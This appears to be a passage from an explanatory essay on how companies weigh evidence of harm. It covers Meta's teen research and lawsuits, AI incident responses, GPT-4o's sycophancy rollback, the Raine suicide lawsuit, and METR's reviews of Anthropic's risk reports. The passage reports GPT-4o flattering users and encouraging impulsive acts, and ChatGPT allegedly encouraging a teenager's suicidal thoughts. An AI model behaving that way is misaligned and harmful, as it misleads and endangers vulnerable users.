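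This objection is serious, and it applies more strongly to bad news than to good. Expectations would probably have made people report feeling better, so a finding of no improvement would have been harder to dismiss. Meta's managers could therefore have had a good reason to trust a reassuring result more. But Fast Company notes that some staff rejected the objection when they discussed the actual results.

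A research plan written before the experiment would help show who was right. If the researchers said in advance how they would detect expectation effects, and the pilot failed that test, ending it was defensible. If managers raised the problem only after seeing the result, their objection would look more like the robot engineer's complaint about the twelve tests. The internal documents were not public when the lawyers filed their account, and Stone accused the lawyers of relying on "cherry-picked quotes".

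The lawyers also alleged that, despite these findings, Meta had told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Even a sound study of people who gave up Facebook for a week might not have provided a figure for teenage girls on Instagram. Such an answer could be narrowly accurate and still give Congress the false impression that the company had found nothing relevant.

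### Why scientists disagree

In 2021, a Meta employee who doubted that social media harmed teenagers could have found support in published research. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed large surveys of British and American teenagers in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Critics replied that the analysis combined social media with television and other uses, and that the link was stronger for girls who used social media heavily. Neither side could tell from correlations alone whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers used it more.

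In experiments, researchers deal with this problem by choosing at random who stops using an app. The largest experiment took place before the 2020 American election. According to Northeastern University, researchers recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, who all deactivated their accounts. One group stayed away for six weeks and the other for one. Because both groups had deactivated, deactivation itself could not easily explain a difference between them.

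The people who stayed away longer reported being happier and less depressed and anxious. The improvement was 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. Participants knew whether they were off the app, so expectations could have affected this result too. The participants were also adults, although the Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

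A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. If Instagram made 4% of its users worse off by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average harm would be 0.04 standard deviations, the same as if it made every user worse off by that amount. A Meta manager who looked at the average and a researcher who had interviewed girls with eating disorders could therefore reach very different conclusions without either ignoring evidence.

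Reviews of the research also disagree. Christopher Ferguson, in *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health* (2024), combined 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine said the evidence did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health at the population level, but accepted that social media could harm some adolescents.

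Haidt and Rausch (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the population in *Social media is harming adolescents*, which presents seven lines of evidence and argues that the harm is large enough to appear in national trends. *Mountains of Evidence*, from After Babel, separates the historical question of whether social media contributed to those trends from the question of whether it is safe for teenagers today. It treats the second question as the urgent one and counts Meta's own studies among the strongest evidence.

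An employee might doubt that Instagram caused the rise in teenage depression after 2010 and still accept that it harms some girls now. Critics should not treat that position as denial. But she would be wrong to use her doubts about what caused the rise to dismiss a survey showing that girls feel worse after looking at other people's posts.

Both sides of the debate have professional identities to protect. Haidt has built much of his public reputation on arguing that phones and social media harm children, and some of his opponents have spent years arguing that these fears are exaggerated.

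### Researchers with ties to the industry

Some outside researchers also have financial or professional ties to the companies. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked whether researchers who published studies of social media in leading journals had previously received funding from the companies, collaborated with them or worked for them. About half of the articles had ties that could have been disclosed, but most of these ties were not. A fairly small group of scientists with lasting relationships with the companies accounted for much of the pattern.

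Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that researchers with industry ties were less likely to study the effects of a platform's own features. Such influence would not require anyone to misjudge evidence. If companies provide data for studies of misinformation but not for studies of their recommendation systems, honest researchers will publish more about misinformation. The public could then get a misleading picture even if each study is sound.

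As with the toxicologists, self-selection or better access to data could explain the difference, so the finding does not show that the researchers' conclusions were biased.

Academics ran the 2020 deactivation experiment with Meta, which had the access needed to recruit tens of thousands of users. The published result was still unfavourable to the company. This counts against the claim that Meta blocked all such research, and makes it harder to argue that its managers thought deactivation experiments were worthless. They may have thought the 2020 experiment was better designed than Mercury, which was smaller, because the control group in the 2020 experiment had also deactivated.

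### Managers and the case for growth

Béjar argues that money determined what managers did with uncertain evidence. The Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports his testimony that Meta put profits ahead of safety and designed its products around how often and how long people used them. If users step away, he said of Meta, "they are not going to make any money". A manager could judge the risk to teenagers accurately and still reject a change because it would lose Meta money.

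Some decisions had a better justification. In a trial called Project Daisy, Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, which teenagers had said made them anxious. Staff told Zuckerberg in 2020 that they had seen no change in overall well-being. Instagram later made hiding likes optional. Any managers who doubted that such changes would help had an experiment to support them, although an average could again have hidden a benefit to a few anxious teenagers.

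A dispute about filters that imitate plastic surgery looks more like a double standard. Massachusetts alleged in a lawsuit that Zuckerberg had rejected a ban on the filters, saying that users wanted them and that he had seen no data showing they were harmful. Margaret Stewart, a vice-president who had supported the ban, replied that she did not think his decision was right given the risks. Whether he applied a double standard depends partly on whether he had asked for equally good data showing that the filters were safe. He may have thought that anyone who wanted to restrict users had the burden of proof, which is a view about policy rather than a misreading of evidence.

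In June 2016, Andrew Bosworth, a vice-president at Facebook, posted an internal memo called "The Ugly" that defended growth without denying that it could cause harm. He wrote that connecting people might lead to someone's death by exposing them to bullies, and added, "Maybe someone dies in a terrorist attack coordinated on our tools." He still argued that anything that connected more people more often was "*de facto* good".

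Bosworth's argument is a clear example of what Bandura called moral justification. He openly described possible deaths and argued that a larger purpose outweighed them. A reader who accepted the argument would not need to dispute a report that Facebook had hurt someone, because the report would not change their view of what the company should do. Better evidence of harm would do little to persuade such a reader.

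BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018. Bosworth then said he did not agree with it, even when he wrote it, and had meant to start a debate. Zuckerberg said he and most people at the company had strongly disagreed with it. Both men had an obvious reason to disavow the memo during a public scandal, but it is also fairly common at work to write something provocative to draw out objections. If Bosworth was telling the truth, the memo shows an argument he expected colleagues to recognise, not his own reasoning. It also predates the Instagram studies and does not discuss teenagers' mental health.

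### What the courts decided

Courts began to rule on Meta's conduct in 2026. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles reached verdicts on consecutive days in March. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) details both cases and the order that followed in August.

| Date in 2026 | Decision or settlement |
|---|---|
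| 24 March | A New Mexico jury finds 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposes a $375 million penalty |
| 25 March | A Los Angeles jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent and awards one young woman $6 million |
| 6 August | A New Mexico judge finds that Meta created a public nuisance and orders it to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention |
| 26 August | Meta and 47 states announce a $17 billion settlement |
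| October | Meta settles with two teenagers around the start of their trial in Los Angeles |

Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The company also said it would appeal the New Mexico order.

The Los Angeles jury found that the two companies had been negligent in designing their apps and had failed to warn about the dangers. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, which can result from greed, pride, bad information or a mistake, so the verdict does not show how anyone at Meta had reasoned. The case also cannot establish how often Instagram harms teenagers, because it concerned only one young woman.

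The New Mexico verdict bears more directly on what people knew. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* describes it as a finding that Meta hid the full scope of the harm its apps did to mental health. That fits deliberate concealment better than sincere denial. But knowledge inside a company can be divided, as it was at Boeing. If a spokesman who has seen only a reassuring summary tells the public that the app is safe, the company has misled people even though he believes what he said. To find self-deception, an investigator would have to trace how one person got from the evidence she read to her conclusion.

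The judge in New Mexico went further, finding that Meta had intentionally used features such as endless scrolling and autoplay to keep people on its apps longer, and that these features contributed to depression, anxiety, self-harm and eating disorders among young people. Someone can intend to hold people's attention without intending to harm them, and can sincerely believe that they enjoy the app. The ruling was a legal judgment on the evidence in one case and did not settle the scientific dispute. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that the judge did not order Meta to change its algorithms, because doing so might conflict with free-speech law and the federal law that protects online platforms.

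The states' trial in Oakland, California, might have shown more about what Meta's managers believed. The states accused Meta of hiding its research, and The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) reports that one document before the court described teenagers as "hooked". Mosseri had begun to testify and Zuckerberg was due to follow when the settlement ended the trial, so the jury made no findings. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* puts the settlement total at up to $17.1 billion, while Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) puts the August settlements with states and territories at up to $18 billion.

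A company that thought it was innocent could also have paid this much to settle, so the payment is not necessarily a confession. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. If it had seen just a 1.2% chance of losing that amount, the expected cost of a trial would have been about $17 billion. Legal experts thought a penalty of that size unlikely or impossible, so this is only an illustration, but smaller penalties and years of further trials would also have been expensive. Similarly, the October settlements with the two teenagers, whom the court identified as S.J. and K.D.B., do not show whether Meta's lawyers, managers or researchers thought Instagram had made the teenagers ill.

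In its settlement with the states, Meta agreed to cap the time children can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day, stop notifications during school hours and limit features such as like counts. If it introduces these changes at different times for different teenagers, researchers will be able to measure their effects much better than the 2019 surveys could.

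## AI companies' responses to harm and to outside criticism

Lawsuits and leaks have shown what some Meta employees wrote to each other about teenagers, but after most AI incidents, outsiders see only the company's public statements. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied companies' public reactions using the AI Incident Database, an archive of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Members of the public submit news reports, and editors check them. Aviation's accident records inspired the database, and its founder hoped developers would use it to learn from each other's failures.

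### How companies respond in public

In 2023 the database's editors began to tag official responses from the organisations that built or used the systems. By March 2025, 48 of the 962 incidents in the database had at least one tagged response. Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports and found that only five met the editors' definition, which requires the organisation to acknowledge the incident directly and on its own initiative. The others were comments that journalists or regulators had obtained from companies, or reactions from people such as victims and lawmakers.

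In those comments, companies often blamed someone else. When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson replied that customers could tailor it to their own practice. When the publisher of Sports Illustrated was accused of running AI-generated articles under invented names, it said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. Both replies resemble displacement of responsibility on Bandura's list, though both may have been accurate.

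Richards and colleagues conclude that accountability does not increase when people know who is responsible.

| Who built and ran the system | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| One known organisation did both | 45% | 33% |
| Nobody knows who did either | 9.4% | 29% |

This comparison is weaker evidence about companies than it seems. About 80% of the incidents with no known culprit involved deepfakes, and the tagged responses came from people who were not responsible for the incidents, so the 29% measures public alarm. For example, after pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, the database recorded 21 responses from parents, the police and legislators.

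The small number of official acknowledgements is better evidence that companies rarely volunteer information, but it also has limits. The database relies almost entirely on English-language news, which favours surprising stories, and a handful of people submitted hundreds of reports each. It would show no action by a company that apologised privately to a customer and fixed the fault.

Three of the official responses were about Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages within a day of its launch; a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy; and Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Richards and colleagues point out that the companies had little room to deny these failures. As with Boeing's missing bolts, a quick admission reveals little about how a company would treat evidence it could plausibly dispute. The companies promised to improve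 but did not explain what they had learned.

### The withdrawal of Galactica

On 15 November 2022, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on about 48 million scientific papers and other texts. Meta promoted it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Users soon posted fluent nonsense it had written, including a history of bears in space, and scientists warned that people would use it to produce convincing fake research. Meta took the demonstration down within three days.

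Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica throughout. When it went offline, he said sarcastically on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it. He had a reasonable argument, since the website warned that the model could make things up and nobody had shown that it had hurt anyone. But users could get false science from Galactica without misusing it, by asking for the kind of article that Meta had advertised.

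LeCun was defending his laboratory's work more than his own, since he ran neither the project nor the launch. The model's lead author, Ross Taylor, was more critical a year later. He wrote that the team had been overstretched and had released an unrefined model without proper checks, despite knowing the likely criticisms. He still thought the model was good. Taylor's account suggests that overwork, more than pride, explains the launch. It does not show what he would have said during the row, when colleagues needed defending. LeCun's posts are better evidence of in-group defence than of his private opinion of the model.

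### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's own description, reproduced in lennxa's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

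In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to users' immediate feedback and too little to how their use of ChatGPT changes over time. It accepted that it had fallen short and promised to change its training methods. In a longer explanation on 2 May, it described what had happened before the launch.

OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that encourage some kinds of answer and discourage others. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* recounts that this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in the company's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI admitted that it had no test for sycophancy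 before launch, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

The programmer Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials (Willison, 2025). Futurism's accusation that the company ignored the testers is a little harsh, because they had not identified the problem as sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

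The user trials were nearly useless for detecting flattery, because people often like it. Suppose that users prefer a new version in 70% of trials if it is simply better, and in 90% if it also flatters them. A good result is then about 1.3 times as likely if the version is flattering, so it should make the company slightly more suspicious. Suppose also that testers sense something wrong with 20% of ordinary updates and 60% of flattering ones, a ratio of 3. Together, a good trial result and the testers' concerns should have raised a 10% suspicion that the update was too flattering to about 30%. That would have justified a few days' delay to test for it.

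Whoever approved the launch seems to have believed the favourable numbers, and may have done so for reasons unrelated to protecting OpenAI's reputation. Engineers are generally taught to prefer measurements to impressions, and a manager who delays every update that a tester finds odd will release very few. Showing a double standard would require knowing what OpenAI did when the numbers were bad and the testers were happy. If it launched anyway, its reliance on measurements would look selective.

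OpenAI's disclosure of the testers' doubts is better evidence of candour than its apology. The company could not have denied the flattery, because users had already noticed it. But outsiders did not know about the doubts, and disclosing them made the company's decision look worse.

### The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, given him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations. They later also alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on discussing suicide to keep users engaged.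 Adam died two weeks before the flattering update to GPT-4o, but the family argued that the model was already too sycophantic.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Its lawyers denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and argued that, if anything had, his "misuse" of the product had contributed. They pointed out that the terms of use barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. They also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and said the company was trying to find fault with everyone else. The case had not yet gone to trial, so no court had tested either account.

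Blaming a dead boy for misusing ChatGPT is a stark example of what Bandura called attribution of blame, but it is very weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believed. In American civil cases, a defendant who leaves a defence out of its answer may lose the right to use it later, so lawyers tend to list every defence available. OpenAI's lawyers would probably have pleaded misuse whether its engineers thought ChatGPT was blameless or were appalled by it.

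Statements outside the lawsuit are more informative. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a specific technical weakness that is relevant to someone who talked to the system for months. In an interview that September, Altman said that many people who killed themselves had probably talked to ChatGPT first, and that the company might have said something better to them. Neither statement concedes the family's claims, and people who draft such posts know that lawyers will read them. Still, the company's leaders do not seem to have persuaded themselves that the product worked as it should.

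The two sides' figures are compatible, because ChatGPT could have recommended a helpline 100 times and still given dangerous replies on other occasions. To judge the safeguards, a court would need to see what ChatGPT wrote when the danger was greatest, which cannot be learned from a total. The number of flagged messages also does not establish that ending the conversations would have saved him.

### METR and Anthropic's risk report

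Anthropic's dispute with METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, was about a future danger. AI systems now help to build their successors, and if they speed up this work enough, their developers may lose track of what the systems are doing. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for this acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two, and if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

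Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the period up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR also read a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

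METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

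The people who had studied the evidence disagreed less than this suggests. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR, like most of those at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. METR's researchers had no stake in Anthropic's reputation and had examined its private evidence, so their agreement with its staff counts against the idea that pride had distorted the staff's estimate. This is close to the comparison that was missing at Cruise and Boeing. However, METR's researchers share some of Anthropic's outlook, and they depended on the company for access.

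The public wording is harder to defend. Readers of the August report could not tell how close the estimate was to 2, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might already have passed 2. Because the omission concerned what the company told others, it looks more like in-group defence or commercial caution than identity-protective reasoning. Anthropic could reply that "less than 2" was true of its best estimate, but it is unclear whether it would have described an estimate of 2.03 as "more than 2" or "about 2".

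No one could have measured the speed-up in Anthropic's AI development precisely enough for small differences to matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Brinsa reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On those figures alone, there was roughly a 40% chance that the true rate exceeded 2. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

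METR relied on other evidence as well, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. The company's explanation is plausible, since a rival would value details of how Anthropic trains its models. But a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same explanation, and readers cannot tell which is the case. They do know that METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where redactions had affected them.

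### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compares three successive filings in which it revised its account of the acceleration.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
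| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models |

Legal caution probably encouraged the disclosure. Investors can sue a company that omits important facts from such a filing, so the company's lawyers had reason to include an unwelcome fact. The last filing does not concede that METR was right about July, because Anthropic based its decision on expectations and said that observations of current models had not determined it. Anthropic had seen METR's work before publication, so the criticism may have influenced the change, but the company may instead have followed its own forecasts.

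Meeting the threshold brings extra safety work and unwelcome attention, but rapid progress also appeals to investors and to staff who are proud of their models, so it is unclear which answer would have flattered the company. In informal polls, employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. People trying to play down the acceleration are unlikely to have given such a high number. However, METR treated it as very loose evidence, and saving an engineer's time does not speed up the whole company as much, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

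Outside critics also had expectations. Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. She was writing in November about evidence up to October, so she and the researchers who leaned the other way about July could both be right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their conclusion contradicted their forecast, so they are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for.

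In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

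The miscount helped Anthropic's case, but about half of honest errors would too. Even if a biased analyst's errors always favoured the company, they would do so only twice as often as an honest analyst's, so this one error is weak evidence of bias. A reviewer could learn more by collecting all the errors in several such reports and counting how many favoured the company. If eight out of eight did, chance would be a poor explanation.

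### Companies that publish bad news about themselves

Anthropic also disclosed things in the August report that it could have kept quiet. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure, a serious lapse in which filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

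Some of these disclosures are more damaging to the company than others. A warning that a model is dangerous can also advertise its abilities, and it suits a company whose staff think of themselves as unusually careful. An admission that the filters were off has no such appeal and contradicts the image of a careful company, so a company bent on protecting that image would have had good reason to omit the admission.

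The critic Zvi Mowshowitz, at first sceptical of such reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that Anthropic would reveal them all. His praise depended on the company not having silently omitted the worst. Outsiders cannot check this from the report itself, but reviewers with access to private documents can check part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is one such review. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept their conclusions.

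### The employees who asked for a right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two with ties to Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help much because it mainly covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

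In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was important, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

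The signatories asked for protection because OpenAI had recently asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had refused to sign one, even though he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024, after it became public. An employee who kept quiet under such terms might have been protecting her savings, so her silence would not show that she thought the company's products were safe.

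All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, which fits the structural explanation. The letter does not show how many of their colleagues agreed with them. It called for better ways to report risks in general and did not describe a particular incident. Neel Nanda, who signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, said he had no specific warning to give about his current or former employers.

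## Experiments on disclosure, accountability and joint research by opponents

The employees who asked for a right to warn wanted to be free to say what they already believed. Legal protection would do little for an engineer who has persuaded herself that her product is safe. Experimenters have studied what makes people with a stake in a question judge it more fairly or less fairly, but their subjects have mostly been doctors, students and forecasters, so applying the results to engineers takes some guesswork.

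### Doctors and drug-company gifts

Gifts from drug companies can influence what doctors prescribe, yet many doctors feel comfortable accepting them. In *Because I'm Worth It*, Sah and Loewenstein (2010) tested one way doctors might justify this to themselves. They surveyed 301 American residents (doctors in training) in paediatrics and family medicine, and told them the survey was about quality of life and values. A control group answered the questions about gifts first. A second group began with questions about the sacrifices they had made for their training, such as how little they slept and how much they owed. A third group answered those questions and then rated the suggestion that stagnant salaries and rising debts justify accepting gifts.

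| What came before the questions about gifts | Share who found gifts acceptable |
|---|---|
| Nothing about sacrifices | 21.7% |
| Questions about sacrifices | 47.5% |
| Questions about sacrifices and a suggested justification | 60.3% |

The second increase is uncertain from these percentages alone, because 13 points barely exceeds its margin of error. It was clearer on the five-point scale the researchers used for their main analysis.

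Just over half of the third group rejected the justification, but reading it seems to have affected them anyway. The reminders and the justification made the most difference to residents who disagreed with it. Residents' sense of hardship was also easy to change. Some chose their salary from a list of ranges that went up to more than $350,000, which put them near the bottom, while others had a list that ended at "$50,000 or more". The researchers varied the list for hours of sleep in a similar way. Of the residents whose lists made them look worse off, 50% rated their working conditions as no better than okay, compared with 37% of the others.

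These residents were judging conduct and did not have to weigh evidence that gifts change prescriptions, so the experiment is better evidence about moral disengagement than about identity-protective reasoning. It also measured what residents said in a short survey, not what they accepted from a sales representative. But it suggests that managers should be careful about how they open an accident review. Praising gamers as a group made them less likely to attack unwelcome research, whereas reminding doctors of the sacrifices they had made in training made them more lenient about gifts. Thanking the robot engineer for six years of lost weekends might have either effect.

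Sah and Loewenstein proposed in their paper that medical training should include critical discussion of such justifications. But in comments reported by Medical Xpress (2010), Loewenstein wanted to prohibit gifts, and Sah doubted that educating doctors about conflicts of interest would make much difference.

A later experiment was more encouraging about education. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, gave nearly 700 Americans a typing task and told them that another participant had made about half as many mistakes. A fictitious "decider" then divided a penalty between the two. People tended to judge the decider's character more favourably when an unfair division saved them money, but this bias disappeared among those who had read an explanation of it. But they read it only minutes before judging, and the fair answer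 was obvious. An engineer might hear a lecture on bias years before an accident, and the evidence would be much harder to interpret.

### Telling people about a conflict of interest

Banning gifts removes a conflict of interest, but organisations more often disclose the conflict and leave it in place. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure.

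Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. People guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high, and the researchers told only some of the guessers about this. The advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the conflict of interest, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

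Suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser with an undisclosed conflict of interest tells a guesser it holds $24, and she believes him. If she knows about the conflict, he says $30 instead. Because she is suspicious, she subtracts $4 and guesses $26, which is further from the truth than the $24 she would have guessed without the warning.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or they may feel morally entitled to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. Other experiments have found that disclosure can lower people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure they feel to follow it.

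Some later experiments were more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, explain that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce disclosure's harmful effects. For example, if listeners later learn how much money was in the jar, they can tell whom to distrust. But Cain and Banker argue that many of the favourable experiments were unrealistic because they made it too clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. A doctor with a conflict of interest usually believes her own advice, and her patient may believe it too. Cain helped run the original experiment and has a reputation to defend, but his objection is good.

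In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, this time with advisers who had to think about their reputations. They found more evidence that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

The robot engineer's situation has few of the features that make disclosure work. Everyone already knows who employs her. Nobody competes with her to explain the braking code, and it may take years to find out whether her assessment was right. If she is biased, she is probably sincere. Readers who know about affiliation bias can guess which way her employer might push her, but not how far to discount a particular objection. Disclosure is more useful when people don't know about the tie, as with many of the social media researchers funded by technology companies.

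### When having to explain oneself helps

Accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to somebody else, can also change people's judgement. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments and reports many benefits. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran some of the best-known ones, told The Atlantic that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

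Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, reviewed when accountability improves judgement. It helps most when people know, before they commit themselves, that they will have to explain how they reached their judgement to an audience whose views they do not know.

Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes an experiment by Tetlock in which people expected to justify their opinions to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they did not know. People who knew their listener's politics shifted their stated opinions towards the listener's, but did not think in more complex ways. When the listener's politics were unknown, people kept their opinions but thought about them in more complex ways, apparently trying to anticipate objections.

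The timing of accountability matters because people who have already taken a position tend to put the extra effort into defending it. In Tetlock's study of a murder trial, accountability made people less inclined to interpret the evidence through their existing theory, but only if they were told about the accountability before they saw the evidence.

Asking people to explain how they made a decision gives them a reason to examine their methods. If they answer only for the result, they may become more defensive and keep investing in a failing plan. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, add that people held accountable for results learn to manipulate them. Managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, changed the timing of shipments to make earnings look steady.

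However, Tetlock and Mellers do not recommend ignoring results. Reviews of process can turn into rituals that impress outsiders but catch few errors. In a forecasting experiment, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that people held accountable for both their methods and their accuracy forecast more accurately than those held accountable only for their methods. Accountability for methods made people better at sharing what they knew. Forecasters regularly see results they can learn from, while an engineer may see only one serious accident in her career.

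Accountability can also change which errors people make without making them better at telling a faulty system from a sound one. In the earlier example, investigators blamed 80% of faulty systems and 20% of sound ones, a ratio of 4. If their managers punished them only for missing faults, they might blame 95% of faulty systems and 50% of sound ones. They would miss fewer faults, but the ratio would fall to 1.9, and an engineer would have good reason to take their findings of fault less seriously.

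### A company review after an accident

Suppose the robot company reviews the warehouse accident three weeks later. The engineer has already sent her colleagues a page of objections to the outside report. A vice-president who has told customers that the robots are safe chairs the review, so the engineer knows what he would like to hear. He asks whether the software caused the injury and who was responsible, but not how she checked the investigators' timestamps or whether she would have accepted twelve tests that cleared her code. This review meets none of Lerner and Tetlock's three conditions, and she may leave it more certain than before.

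The real cases had similar problems. Cruise had already committed to its "complete stop" statement by the time senior leaders discussed the dragging. Boeing told the FAA that it had relied on engineering judgement about the false sensor reading, and a reviewer interested in process would have asked what that judgement was based on.

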